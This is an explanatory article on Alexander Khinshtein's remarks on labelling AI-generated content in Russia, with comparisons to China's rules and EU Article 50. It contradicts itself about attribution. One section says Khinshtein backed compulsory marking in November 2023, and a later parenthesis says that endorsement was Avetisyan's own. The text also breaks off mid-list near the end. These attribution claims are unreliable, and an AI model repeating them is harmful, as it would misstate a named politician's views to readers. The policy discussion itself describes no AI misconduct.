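# Alexander Khinshtein on mandatory labelling of AI-generated content in Russia

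## Khinshtein's office and the first proposals for labels in 2023

Alexander Khinshtein (born 1974) is a Russian politician and former journalist. He entered the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, in December 2003 and represented the ruling party, United Russia, there for almost 21 years. From 22 January 2020 to 11 December 2024 he chaired the Duma's information policy committee, which reviews bills on the internet and the media. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin appointed him acting governor of Kursk Oblast, a region on the Ukrainian border, and he has been its elected governor since September 2025.

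Khinshtein was committee chairman when Russians began to debate labelling, which means marking images, video, sound or text to show that AI made or altered them. By mid-2023 a university rector had asked the government for compulsory labels, and Khinshtein's deputy on the committee had supported them. Khinshtein's known remarks on the subject date from 2024.

The importance of those remarks depends partly on a committee chairman's powers, which are more limited than the title suggests. Any deputy can introduce a bill, whether or not he chairs a committee, and so can the president, the government, a senator or a regional legislature. The committee that covers the bill's subject checks it first and passes it to the Duma Council, which sets the chamber's agenda. According to the law firm KKMP, the 2025 labelling bill reached this step on 14 November of that year, after Khinshtein had left. The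 committee then recommends that the chamber adopt or reject the bill, and before the second reading it sorts the proposed amendments into those it supports and those it doesn't.

The chairman convenes the committee's meetings, shapes their agenda and speaks for the committee in public, which gives him influence over timing and wording. But he has only one vote on the committee, and its recommendation does not bind the Duma, where a federal law needs 226 of the 450 votes. A bill that passes then goes to the upper house and the president. So when a chairman tells a news agency that a law is needed, he may be describing work in progress, his party's line or only his own opinion, rather than a decision by the Duma.

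### How labelling works

A visible label is a caption, sign or watermark that viewers can see, or a notice that listeners can hear. A machine-readable mark is meant for software and may be a tag in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture or recording. It may also be a hidden watermark, a faint pattern that the AI system adds to the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, and that a detector can find if it is set up to look for that pattern.

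Both kinds are fragile. Anyone can crop out a caption, and a screenshot usually doesn't keep the metadata. Hidden watermarks tend to last longer, but heavy editing can degrade them, and a person can't use them without the detector. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of someone who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark, even though the AI company may have fully met its legal duty.

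Hidden watermarks can also serve purposes unrelated to AI. In *Технологические возможности маркировки контента* ("Technological possibilities of content marking"), a talk to a Moscow audience, Yuri Markin (2026) of the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences said they can be used to prove who owns a file and trace how copies of it spread. The technique that flags a synthetic video can therefore also carry information about where a particular copy came from. Whether a law requires a mark and which of these uses it requires are separate choices.

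Another question is who should apply the label. One option is the AI service, and in 2024 Anton Nemkin, a member of the information policy committee, favoured starting there. Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’* reports that he wanted Russian AI services to label every generated text automatically, because it was not yet clear how to tell how far a machine had taken part in a piece of writing. When a service applies the label, there is at least no doubt that it generated the text. But a rule for Russian services does little about foreign ones, or about a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

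Platforms could also be responsible for labelling. Meta announced that it would add a "Made using AI" tag where it detected signs that a neural network had been used, and would let users add the tag themselves. Since 18 March 2024, YouTube has required creators to tag realistic AI-made video that could mislead, though not animation, colour correction or beauty filters. A platform sees nearly everything that circulates on it but has to infer where it came from. Uploaders usually know the origin, but those who mean to deceive have a strong incentive not to disclose it.

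Whoever does the labelling also needs to know what the rule covers. Airat Khairullin, the digital minister of the Russian republic of Tatarstan, asked in comments to Realnoe Vremya how the rule would treat work that a person and a neural network make together, how much human contribution would exempt it, and whether the rule would cover things people make for themselves or only commercial content. Azamat Sirazhdinov, who runs the company GO Digital, argued in Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling* that AI will soon be involved in almost everything online, so a rule covering all of it would put labels on every website and create noise. Ivan Nikanov of Innopolis University shared this concern but proposed selective labelling in news, politics and the use of real people's images, where authenticity matters most.

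### The RTU MIREA letter

The Russian debate began in May 2023 with a very broad proposal from Stanislav Kudzh, rector of the Moscow technical university RTU MIREA. In a letter to Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, Kudzh asked for mandatory labelling of content created with neural networks, using a "special graphic sign", and for a programme to protect critically important infrastructure from cyberattacks carried out with neural networks. The news agency TASS obtained the letter, and www1.ru retold its contents.

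The quoted wording includes no design for the sign, no threshold for how much AI involvement would require it, and no mention of machine-readable marks. Kudzh was more definite about procedure. He placed the label within the federal project "Artificial Intelligence", part of the national programme "Digital Economy", and asked for a government decree. The cabinet issues decrees without the Duma, so Khinshtein's committee would have had no formal part in writing the rule. But the Duma would have had to amend the Code of Administrative Offences to introduce fines for ignoring the labelling rule.

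Kudzh's reasons support his second request much better than his first. Experts polled by the university ranked a possible growth in cybercrime as the main danger of neural networks. Kudzh warned that widespread use of the technology, even for entertainment, put users' personal data at risk, and that within a few years neural networks would break through software protection far more effectively than people. These are arguments for better security, but a graphic sign on a picture does not stop anyone from breaking into a power company or protect the photographs people upload to an entertainment app. A decent case for labels can be made on the grounds of deception, but Kudzh hardly makes it in the reported passages of the letter.

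Deputies made that case a month later, in June 2023, when the Duma began work on the concept of a bill. According to Realnoe Vremya's *Labelling AI-generated content*, the bill's stated purpose was to reduce the risks from fake news. Anton Gorelkin, deputy chairman of the information policy committee under Khinshtein, said that labelling deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio that imitate a real person or event), together with liability for spreading them unlabelled, looked like an effective measure to protect citizens. His proposal was much narrower than Kudzh's, which would also have required a label on a cartoon made with an image generator.

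### Avetisyan on detection

Holding people liable for unlabelled deepfakes requires a way to identify deepfakes. In November 2023 Arutyun Avetisyan, the director of the Institute for System Programming, said that nobody could do this reliably. TASS's *No technology to check truthfulness of neural networks content now* quotes him on Kandinsky, an image generator built by the Russian bank Sber. He said it would be excellent to press a button and know for certain that Kandinsky had produced a given item, but "no such technologies exist in nature". The headline refers to truthfulness, but his example concerns origin. A generated picture can illustrate a true story, and a genuine photograph can mislead if its caption is false.

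Khinshtein nevertheless backed compulsory marking. He reportedly reasoned that countries will inevitably bring AI into every sphere, so it is important to create trusted technologies, develop procedures for regulating the field and discuss the technology in public. There is also a more direct argument, which seems a good one. If nobody can establish afterwards where a picture came from, the system should record its origin when it makes the picture. A hidden watermark does this, and a detector then only has to find the pattern the generator added, instead of assessing whether the picture looks artificial.

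The same premise also weakens enforcement. If Avetisyan was right, an inspector has no dependable technical test to contradict someone who claims to have filmed an unmarked video, and has to rely on witnesses, account records or the original file. Marking then works well for companies that intend to comply but badly against people who set out to deceive, who were the people Gorelkin had in mind. It could even help them a little, if audiences come to assume that anything without a label is real. TASS reports no answer from Avetisyan on this point. Detection tools can be useful as evidence without being perfect, so the objection doesn't rule out a duty on users, but such a duty is much harder to enforce than one on the companies that run the generators.

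### China: from deep synthesis to compulsory metadata

China already had binding rules when Kudzh wrote his letter. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, took effect on 10 January 2023. The internet regulator and two ministries issued them, not the legislature, so in form they are closer to the decree Kudzh wanted than to a Duma bill.

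The main duty fell on the companies providing the service, which had to add a technical mark to everything their systems generated or edited, without interfering with use. They also had to add a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public. The provisions listed the main cases: text or dialogue that simulates a real person, synthetic or imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic immersive scenes. For other output, the provider only had to offer a labelling function and tell users about it, an idea that reappeared in Russia's AI law of 2026. The provisions also barred anyone from removing or hiding the marks. Interim measures on generative AI, in force from 15 August 2023, extended the labelling duty to generative services offered to the public in China, but not to systems that companies or institutes develop without offering them to the public.

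The rules that apply in December 2026 are stricter and more exact. New labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with what Realnoe Vremya describes as the first mandatory national standard for such labels. Providers must put a visible or audible label on the kinds of output that the 2023 provisions identified as likely to confuse people. They must also add a metadata tag to the file stating that the content is synthetic and giving the provider and a reference number. Hidden watermarks are encouraged but optional.

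Users must also declare any AI-made content they post, and platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If a platform finds a tag, it tells viewers that the item is AI-generated. If there is no tag but the uploader has declared AI use, the platform says that the item may be generated. If there is neither a tag nor a declaration, but the platform detects other traces of generation, it marks the item as suspected. This is a fairly practical answer to the problem Avetisyan described, since the platform can express doubt without proving anything, though false suspicion of genuine footage is an obvious drawback. The main exemption allows a provider to leave off the visible label at a user's request, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps the relevant records for at least six months.

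### The European Union: Article 50

The European model was still a draft in November 2023. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Article 50 contains the labelling duties and, according to the European Commission, has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides these duties between "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them.

Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. Under the wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover tools that assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially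 unchanged, nor certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. European Commission guidelines add a narrow exemption for some business-to-business and industrial output.

Deployers are responsible for visible labels, which far less content needs than hidden marks. They must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An AI-generated image of a dragon needs only the provider's hidden mark, while a realistic fake of a minister giving a speech also needs a label that people can perceive. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reads the guidelines as requiring that label when people first encounter the content, in a form they can see or hear without special tools. The rules are evidently lighter for artistic, satirical or fictional works, whose makers must still disclose a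 deepfake but, according to Mondaq, may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. People using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, so the EU requires less of ordinary users than China does. Article 50 also does not require a platform to label content merely because it hosts what others upload.

Shortly before the rules began to apply, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. It gave no extra time for newer systems or for deployers' duty to label deepfakes. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the only amendment to Article 50 itself concerned its paragraph on codes of practice. The grace period has now ended. A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to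 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The requirements for a sufficient mark are less settled. A code of practice calls for several layers of machine-readable marking, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) stresses that signing the code is voluntary and that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has also proposed "AI-generated" icons, three years after Kudzh asked Shadaev for a special graphic sign.

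## What Khinshtein said about labels and an AI law in 2024

By February 2024 the Russian government had begun to address deepfakes itself, mainly because of fraud. In "fake boss scams", criminals posed as a victim's employer to get confidential company information. The digital ministry, the Interior Ministry and Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, had until 1 November to write rules on deepfakes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Targets Deepfakes Amid Surge in Phone Scams* (2024), which cited the business daily Vedomosti. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin also gave the digital ministry until 19 March to propose ways of identifying unreliable AI-generated material.

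Labelling such material tells viewers in advance where it came from, while identifying it means examining an item that nobody has marked. The headline of www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* announced that Russia would label content from neural networks, but the article describes only an order to identify unreliable data. The ministry's response also concerned identification. On 22 March, www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Affairs to Hunt Deepfakes* (2024) reported that officials were discussing a single platform to detect such material, which forensic scientists and security specialists were doing by hand, one photo or video at a time.

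To show the scale of the problem, www1.ru cited a Russian non-profit that had counted 4,000 fakes online in 2023 and 12,000 cases of people spreading them. Experts expected 4,500 fakes in 2024. It did not report how many involved AI, so the figures are weak evidence about deepfakes.

### The February remark

Khinshtein's first known remark on labels comes from the same article. He saw deepfakes as a big problem and stressed that cybercriminals had begun to generate people's voices as well as their images. He also said that labelling generated content would require many new terms in legislation, including "deepfake" and "neural network", and that this was a lot of work. (The endorsement of compulsory marking in November 2023, attributed to Khinshtein above in the account of Avetisyan's views, was Avetisyan's own.)

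The article paraphrases Khinshtein throughout and credits "RG", the usual abbreviation for the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The original interview has not been found, so his exact words and the question he was answering are unknown. www1.ru introduces the point about new terms with "however", which makes it sound like an objection to labels, but that word may be the journalist's.

His concern about voices had some legal basis. Russian law already prohibited the unauthorised use of a person's image, but it did not explicitly ban audio deepfakes, according to Stanislav Goncharov, a cybersecurity expert cited by The Moscow Times. Still, labelling is difficult to apply to phone calls that use a cloned voice, because each call reaches one victim, no platform hosts it, and the caller would have to disclose at the start that the voice is fake.

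### The argument from definitions

Khinshtein's point about terms is reasonable if a labelling duty carries penalties. People should be able to work out beforehand whether the rule applies to them, and officials need to know what they must prove to impose a fine. If the statute is unclear, officials end up deciding case by case who has broken the law. Vagueness does less harm in a voluntary scheme such as Meta's, where unclear criteria for an AI tag would mean that some pictures get the wrong tag.

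The term "neural network" shows how hard it is to draft a definition. Phone cameras use neural networks to sharpen ordinary photographs, so a rule covering everything made with one would include most holiday pictures. It would also miss a video that a skilled editor faked without a neural network. "Deepfake" better describes the harm that worries legislators, but it needs limits too. The drafters would have to decide whether it covers an obvious parody, or an actor's own voice dubbed into another language with the actor's consent, and whether the maker must have intended to deceive.

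Khinshtein was right about the state of Russian law. In *The concept of deepfake in Russian law*, Bodrov and Lebedeva (2023) found that no statute defined deepfakes and that scholars' definitions contradicted one another. The same two lawyers' later paper, *Prospects of Legal Regulation and Algorithm for Marking Generative Content* (2024), considers a procedure for marking and concludes that Russia needs new legal norms as well as better versions of the existing ones. Demkin (2024) notes in *Deepfakes* that Russia's Supreme Court described deepfakes in June 2024, but a court's description does not specify what a website or an AI company must label.

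The argument shows that a labelling law needs careful drafting, but not that labels are a bad idea or have to wait. China had managed this a year earlier, with provisions that described what the technology does and listed the cases needing a conspicuous label. Other countries have done something similar. Vladimir Nikishin (2026) of Kutafin Moscow State Law University observes that laws outside the English-speaking world usually cover deepfakes by defining the use of the technology behind them. He also says that the lack of a uniform approach still makes effective regulation difficult.

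A definition can also be too broad to be useful for labelling. In September 2025 a Duma working group proposed to define AI as any data system, software or hardware that can process information in a way "reminiscent of intelligent behavior". According to www1.ru (2025), such a system would use machine learning or statistical methods to produce content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions. That covers spam filters and weather forecasting software. The definition could open a general statute, but a labelling rule would need a much narrower one. The AI law of 2026 handles breadth differently. It defines AI but attaches its main obligations to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026).

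Even with excellent definitions, an inspector would still have to establish whether AI had produced an unlabelled video, a difficulty Avetisyan had described in 2023. Vasil Zakiev, a technology entrepreneur from Tatarstan, raised it again in Realnoe Vremya in 2024. He called labelling tempting but hard to implement, because people already could not tell professionally made AI content from real content, and he wanted the government to focus on public awareness.

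People who set out to deceive would also leave the label off, and someone prepared to commit fraud is unlikely to fear a smaller penalty for a missing label. The law would still need definitions even if detection improved. A perfect detector could establish that AI had retouched a wedding photograph, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether such a photograph needs a label.

Of these difficulties, Khinshtein is on record as raising only the lack of definitions. He talked about cybercriminals, but he did not say in either of his known statements that they would ignore a labelling rule. Gorelkin, the committee's deputy chairman, made that objection in April 2026, more than a year after Khinshtein had left. Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026) reported him as saying that "scammers, of course, would not label anything".

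### The April statement on an AI law

Khinshtein made his longer statement to journalists on 11 April 2024, before a committee meeting. According to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024), he wanted a separate law on AI that would not hamper its development. He welcomed the declarations on ethical AI that businesses had accepted, but thought Russia obviously needed a law as well. He said AI then appeared in only two Russian laws, and only "in the form of referencing norms", which are provisions that point to rules elsewhere.

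Khinshtein called writing an AI law a major and serious job, because legislators had to take care "not to arrest technical progress". But he considered it obvious that the state must regulate AI, since it was entering more and more spheres of life. Deputies would discuss the matter as part of the Digital Code, a planned single code of Russian digital law that they were working on with the digital ministry. Discussion had started, but nobody had begun drafting the law. He also said that AI must exist within defined boundaries and under human control. An ordinary PC can carry out more operations per second than a person, he said, but "a PC depends on us, not we on it".

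Khinshtein did not mention labels, watermarks or deepfakes in the statement. His remarks on human control are the closest he came to the subject, but they concern who directs an AI system, not whether audiences are told where a picture or recording came from. A general AI law can include labelling duties, as the EU's does, but Khinshtein did not say that Russia's should.

His argument for a law based on the limits of ethical declarations seems the strongest, since a declaration restrains only the companies willing to follow it. His comparison with the internet is weaker. He asked, "Today we regulate the internet, so why should we not regulate AI?" Internet regulation shows that a state can regulate a broad technology, but not which uses of AI need new rules, or whether one general law would handle them better than amendments to the existing laws on banking, medicine or the media.

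Khinshtein did not name the two laws he had in mind. When he said that drafting had not started, he was talking about a law for AI in general. The Duma passed a narrower bill on 19 June 2024, covering AI in "experimental legal regimes", under which companies can test new technology with some of the usual rules relaxed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*, the bill widened responsibility for damage during tests, provided for identifying the people responsible for AI incidents and created a commission to deal with the damage.

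It is also slightly unclear whether he wanted a separate law. Interfax used the word "separate", but in the passages it quotes, he asked for a law covering "the AI sphere in general" and called AI one of the topics of the Digital Code, so a chapter of the code might have satisfied him.

In May 2024 the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said he hoped to present a first version of the code in mid-2025 and submit it to the Duma by the end of that year. If AI rules had to wait for the code, deputies would not have begun formally considering them for about a year and a half. Interfax's *Russian ministry expects to unveil draft Digital Code in mid-2025* (2024) adds that Shadaev had earlier expected the code to be ready in 2026 at the earliest. He wanted it to bring together regulation he described as "very fragmented", and he called it a big, difficult and complex undertaking. The Duma eventually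 passed a standalone AI law in July 2026.

The February and April statements are compatible. A general AI law could supply some of the definitions a labelling rule would need, which would be a good reason to pass the general law first. But Khinshtein is not on record as proposing that order, and he may not have connected the two subjects.

### Whether he thought labels necessary, and the foreign examples

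In February, Khinshtein said that labels would take a lot of legal work, and in April he called a law on AI necessary. No known statement of his calls labels themselves either necessary or premature. The February remark could equally be a supporter's warning to colleagues about the workload or a sceptic's attempt to put the project off, and without the original interview there is little basis for choosing between these readings. His view of deepfakes as a serious problem doesn't settle the question, because people who share that view can prefer detection, heavier sentences or public education.

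He is also not known to have compared labels in Russia with those in China or the European Union. In the February article, the lawyer Sofia Zalutskaya said that regulating deepfakes required a serious body of mandatory rules and gave China's strict restrictions as an example. Khinshtein's remarks directly follow hers, so a reader could easily attribute the comparison to him by mistake. In April, his only comparison was with the regulation of the internet.

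Other Russians were studying foreign regulation at the time. Vinogradov and Kuznetsova (2024), two legal scholars at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, published an article on how foreign countries regulate deepfakes. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, later proposed studying the Chinese approach (Interfax, *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices*, 2025), but Khinshtein had left the chamber a year earlier. Foreign examples would have helped Khinshtein's argument because they show how other legislators had dealt with the missing terms.

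### Nemkin and Gorelkin

Anton Nemkin, who sat on Khinshtein's committee, was much more specific about labels. In 2024 he said that deputies were studying other countries' laws and consulting experts about a labelling bill. According to Realnoe Vremya, he feared that uncontrolled AI services would produce huge quantities of unverified text and even invented facts and figures. He suggested unobtrusive graphic signs or watermarks that every user would still notice.

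His plan to start with text from Russian AI services avoids part of the problem Khinshtein had raised, because the law would only have to specify which services it covers, not define "deepfake". But the label would be very broad, appearing on a letter to a landlord as well as on an invented news report.

Nemkin's first step concerned text, which was also an odd place to start if the worry was forged voices and faces. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American AI companies, which called for watermarks on visual and audio content, according to Realnoe Vremya. Starting with text fits Nemkin's fear of invented facts better than Khinshtein's fear of cloned voices.

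Nemkin's plan for Roskomnadzor would have raised the same difficult questions. He wanted the regulator to identify "destructive" AI-made content. Websites would then have to label it, or the authorities would block it if someone was distributing it for illegal purposes. "Destructive" needs a definition at least as much as "deepfake" does, and applying it means judging the content, not its origin. The regulator would also need a way to tell whether AI had made the item. Nemkin gave no date for the bill.

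Gorelkin was closer to Khinshtein on what to do first. In September 2024 he said that Russia first needed "the basic definitions", including what a deepfake is and what kinds exist. He hoped to present a bill in the Duma's autumn session, according to RT's *Russian MPs to tackle deepfakes* (2024). Khinshtein, by contrast, was reported as saying only that there was much to do.

In June 2023 Gorelkin had supported labels together with liability for spreading unlabelled deepfakes, but he did not mention labels in the remarks that RT reported. He suggested considering a complete ban on AI in election campaigning. He also pointed to work at the Interior Ministry on making the use of AI an aggravating factor in criminal law, and thought electoral law could take the same approach. With a ban, voters would not have to interpret labels, but someone would still have to recognise AI-made campaign material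 to enforce it. In 2025 the government called a deputies' bill to treat AI as an aggravating circumstance premature, www1.ru reported.

### Nilov's bill on crimes committed with deepfakes

Yaroslav Nilov, a deputy from outside the information policy committee, had drafted a more developed proposal for punishing misuse by June 2024. He chaired the Duma's committee on labour, social policy and veterans' affairs. His draft added a "qualifying element" to existing crimes, including defamation, theft, fraud, extortion and causing property damage by deception, but did not cover labels. A qualifying element is a circumstance that makes an offence more serious and its penalty heavier. Nilov argued that forged voices had left many people with nothing, according to www1.ru's *Criminal liability may be introduced in Russia for deepfakes* (2024), which cited the newspaper Izvestia.

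The bill had reached the Duma by mid-September. Under the version described in www1.ru's *They Will Fight Back* (2024), defamation using a victim's voice, image or biometric data could bring a fine of up to 1.5 million roubles or up to two years in prison. Fraud using deepfakes could bring a fine of up to 400,000 roubles or up to six years in prison.

For the crimes that worried Khinshtein in February, this approach has clear advantages over labels. It applies to private telephone calls as well as public videos, and it doesn't depend on the criminal's honesty. The draft also avoided the missing term by referring to the use of an image or voice, "including falsified or artificially created", so a court would not have to decide whether a recording was technically a deepfake. But criminal law applies only after the harm is done, and the police still have to find the offender. It also doesn't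 help viewers tell whether a video is real.

Lawyers had told Vedomosti in February that legislation on deepfakes might be excessive, because crimes committed with them were already punishable. Senator Alexey Pushkov, who chaired the upper house's commission on information policy, took the opposite view in TASS's *Russia may adopt bill on punishment for deepfakes use in summer of 2025*. He called the bill unprecedented because Russia had never had a punishment for falsifying video footage and voices. Both positions can be right, since using a cloned voice for fraud was already a crime, and the bill would have made the cloning a reason for a heavier sentence.

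Khinshtein is not on record as commenting on Nilov's bill. The government wanted more work on the bill and noted in its review that legislation did not yet regulate identity-substitution technology, a gap much like the one Khinshtein had described in February. Pushkov hoped the Duma would pass the bill at first reading by the summer of 2025.

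## What became of mandatory labelling after he left the Duma

In July 2025 Sergei Boyarsky, Khinshtein's successor as head of the information policy committee, called for compulsory labels on text, video and images. www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* quotes him as saying "a person has the right to know who wrote the text". He argued that many media outlets were already using AI to write and process material automatically, and that readers did not always realise it.

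Boyarsky went further than Khinshtein is known to have gone, and he was addressing a different problem. Khinshtein had talked about cybercriminals, who have strong reasons to leave a label off. Most news outlets would probably comply, because they publish under their own names and have reputations to lose. That makes Boyarsky's case for labels stronger, although it offers little to victims of fraud. But he was giving his own opinion, and nine months later the committee advised the Duma to reject a much narrower bill.

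### The labelling bill of 2025

Three deputies, Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin, sponsored the labelling bill, which reached the Duma in November 2025. It covered only "synthetic video material", which according to KKMP means video that AI has fully or partially created, modified or processed, resulting in a picture that imitates real objects, people, events or actions. The bill did not cover text, still images or sound recordings, even if AI had made them entirely.

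The owners of "information resources" would have been responsible for labelling. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law on Information, Information Technologies, and the Protection of Information* lists social networks and video-hosting platforms among these resources. Owners would have had to show a notice such as "Generated by AI" in a prominent place for as long as the video played. They would also have had to add a machine-readable mark to the file's metadata, recording the use of AI, the date of the mark and the identity of the resource's owner. The mark had to survive copying and downloading and be removable only with special tools.

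Unlike China's tag, the metadata would have identified the website that labelled the content but not the AI service that made it.

A companion bill, No. 1069331-8, would have fined resource owners who failed to label AI-generated content. The proposed fines were 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for individuals, 100,000 to 200,000 for officials, and 200,000 to 500,000 for companies. The bill was returned to its sponsors on 28 November 2025 because it lacked the government's written opinion, so the labelling bill went forward without the fines.

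For a large platform, the cost of complying could easily have exceeded the fine. KKMP warned that platform owners would need automatic systems to find synthetic video and would have to change how they process uploads. They would also have to check videos already on their sites, because an old unlabelled clip might count as a violation once the law took effect. The bill did not require the people who made the videos to declare anything, so platforms would have had to work out the origin of each upload, which Avetisyan had said in 2023 was impossible to do reliably.

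### Three videos under the bill's definition

A video met the definition if AI had "fully or partially created, modified, or processed" it and the resulting picture imitated something real.

Suppose someone generates a video of a governor ordering an evacuation that he never ordered. The video clearly needs both marks, because AI created all of it and it imitates a real person and a real kind of event.

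Suppose a journalist films a genuine interview beside a busy road and uses AI to remove the traffic noise. The interview probably needs no label, because cleaning up the sound does not create a picture of anything. This is less certain if the software removes visual noise, the grain in dark footage, because it then recalculates much of the picture. KKMP considered it unclear whether the definition covered noise removal, colour correction and similar improvements.

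A phone filter is the hardest case. Suppose someone films a friend at dinner and applies a filter that smooths her skin and warms the colours. If the filter uses machine learning, AI has processed the video, but whether the result "imitates" a real person depends on how an official reads the word. On the natural reading, the video needs no label because it shows the friend and doesn't imitate her. A stricter official could answer that the software has redrawn her face to look like a real one, as a deepfake does. If the filter gives her a film star's face, the video needs a label on either reading.

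So only the generated speech definitely needs a label. The interview probably doesn't, and whether the filter does depends on who is enforcing the law. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "processed", which covers nearly everything people film on a modern phone and leaves "imitates" to exclude the harmless material. Khinshtein's 2024 warning about the work of defining terms looks justified here, even though the bill's sponsors didn't use the word "deepfake".

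The definition was also too narrow in one respect. Read literally, it requires no label on a real video of a minister, filmed from behind, whose words have been replaced with a cloned voice. AI has completely changed the video's meaning but has not created a new picture. Khinshtein had singled out cloned voices as one of the dangers.

Deputies could have fixed these problems before a second reading. An exemption for standard editing, like the EU's, would have dealt with the examples of the filter and the interview, and a reference to imitated voices would have covered the case of the minister.

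### The rejection and Gorelkin's objections

In April 2026, the information policy committee recommended rejecting the bill. Business Magazine reported that the committee considered it excessive and hard to implement. Anton Gorelkin said that fraudsters would not label anything and that people would have to label "90% of the entire internet". The Duma rejected the bill on 10 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information*.

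The 90% figure is a poor argument against this bill, which applied only to video that imitates something real. It was also a forecast. According to www1.ru's summary of his TASS interview about the government's separate draft AI law, Gorelkin said that AI made more than half of the content on social platforms and that this share might grow to 90%. He gave no source for either number in the reported remarks. His objection applies much better to the broad labels that Boyarsky had suggested.

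Gorelkin made a better point in the June debate, when he called the measure difficult to implement. He said the sponsors had not specified at what stage the label would be applied or who would be liable if it was wrong. Gusev's speech supported that criticism. According to the trade publication Sostav, he told the chamber that people who post an unlabelled AI video on their social media are responsible for it. The law firm KKMP, however, read the bill as putting the whole burden on the resource's owner and none on the creator. The text was not ready if its sponsor and a law firm could disagree about who had to comply.

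Gusev also said labels would require no additional spending, which is hard to reconcile with the systems KKMP expected platforms to build. His main evidence that labels were needed was that 70% of citizens could not tell an AI-made video from a real one. A week earlier, the state broadcaster's site Vesti had carried media manager Alexei Goreslavsky's opposite claim that most users can tell. Neither claim means much unless we know which videos people watched, and generators improve so quickly that any such result soon becomes outdated.

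Supporters can fairly reply that legislators don't usually drop a rule because the worst offenders, in this case fraudsters, will break it. Much misleading AI video comes from people who are not criminals, such as advertisers, bloggers looking for views, and news sites short of footage. Many of them would label their work if the law required it, and the authorities could prosecute those who refused without having to prove fraud or intent to harm.

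This reply suits Boyarsky's aim of informing audiences, but it does not solve the problem of detection. A narrow duty on AI services and professional publishers would reduce that problem, because their records would often show where a video came from. Gorelkin had backed labels for deepfakes in 2023. The 2025 bill had a similar target but made platforms responsible, and he objected to the cost of making them check everything.

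### Labels for human-made work

Gorelkin proposed labelling what people make without AI instead. He compared such work to farm produce in a shop, which carries a special label because most of the food around it is industrial. If AI-made material becomes the great majority, this approach would need far fewer labels, and human authors would have a reason to apply them.

Other members of the committee discussed the idea in the summer of 2026. Andrei Svintsov, a deputy chairman, told TASS that an ordinary photo filter already counts as AI processing, so mandatory labelling would put a mark on everything. The radio station Govorit Moskva reported that he also said work was under way on the opposite approach. In August Marina Kim, a first deputy chairman, compared the label to a sign on vegetables grown without pesticides. Vesti reported her estimate that AI now generates up to 70% of online content,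 compared with 20% earlier.

Svintsov's argument against AI labels also counts against his alternative, a label for human-made content. If a photo filter makes a picture AI content, hardly any photograph taken on a phone could carry a human-made label. The drafters were hoping to avoid deciding how much AI is too much, but they would still need to.

Human authorship is also harder to verify. An AI service can put a hidden watermark in its output, but a person writing an essay leaves no equivalent signal, a problem www1.ru raised in its report on Gorelkin's plan. Some cameras now cryptographically sign photographs when they take them, which helps with news pictures but not with text or music. Fraudsters who would never admit to using AI would also readily label a fake as human-made. This false label does more harm than a missing one because it gives viewers a reason to believe the fake.

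### The AI law of 2026

The government had meanwhile been working on its own bill. The digital ministry published a draft in mid-March 2026 that required labels on audiovisual material and obliged platforms to check them. By 8 May, Vesti was reporting that online platforms would not be responsible for checking AI content. When the bill reached the Duma, it no longer included the duty on users either.

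In early July, the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told RIA Novosti that the government had substantially revised the bill after hearing from businesses. The business news agency Prime reported that one reason for dropping the platforms' duty was the lack of developed and accessible tools for detecting generated content. Avetisyan had made the same point in 2023. It is a sound reason not to make platforms police uploads, but it doesn't explain why AI services should not have to mark their own output, which they can identify without a detector.

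The rest of the bill shrank as well. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that the first version would have regulated the entire AI market. The final version focuses on large foundation models, and its title changed from the "principles of state regulation" of AI to "supporting the development" of AI, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Khinshtein had asked in April 2024 for a law that would not hold back technical progress, and this one resembles what he wanted in that respect, though no source connects him with its drafting.

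The Duma passed the AI bill in two days, with the first reading on 7 July and the second and third on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*. The upper house approved it on 17 July (Interfax, *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). President Putin then signed it, and the official text appeared on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

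Under the law, anyone who uses a large foundation model to make audio or visual material may add a warning that AI was involved. Two groups of companies have to make this possible:

- Owners of the models must let users embed the warning in the audio, video or image files they generate.
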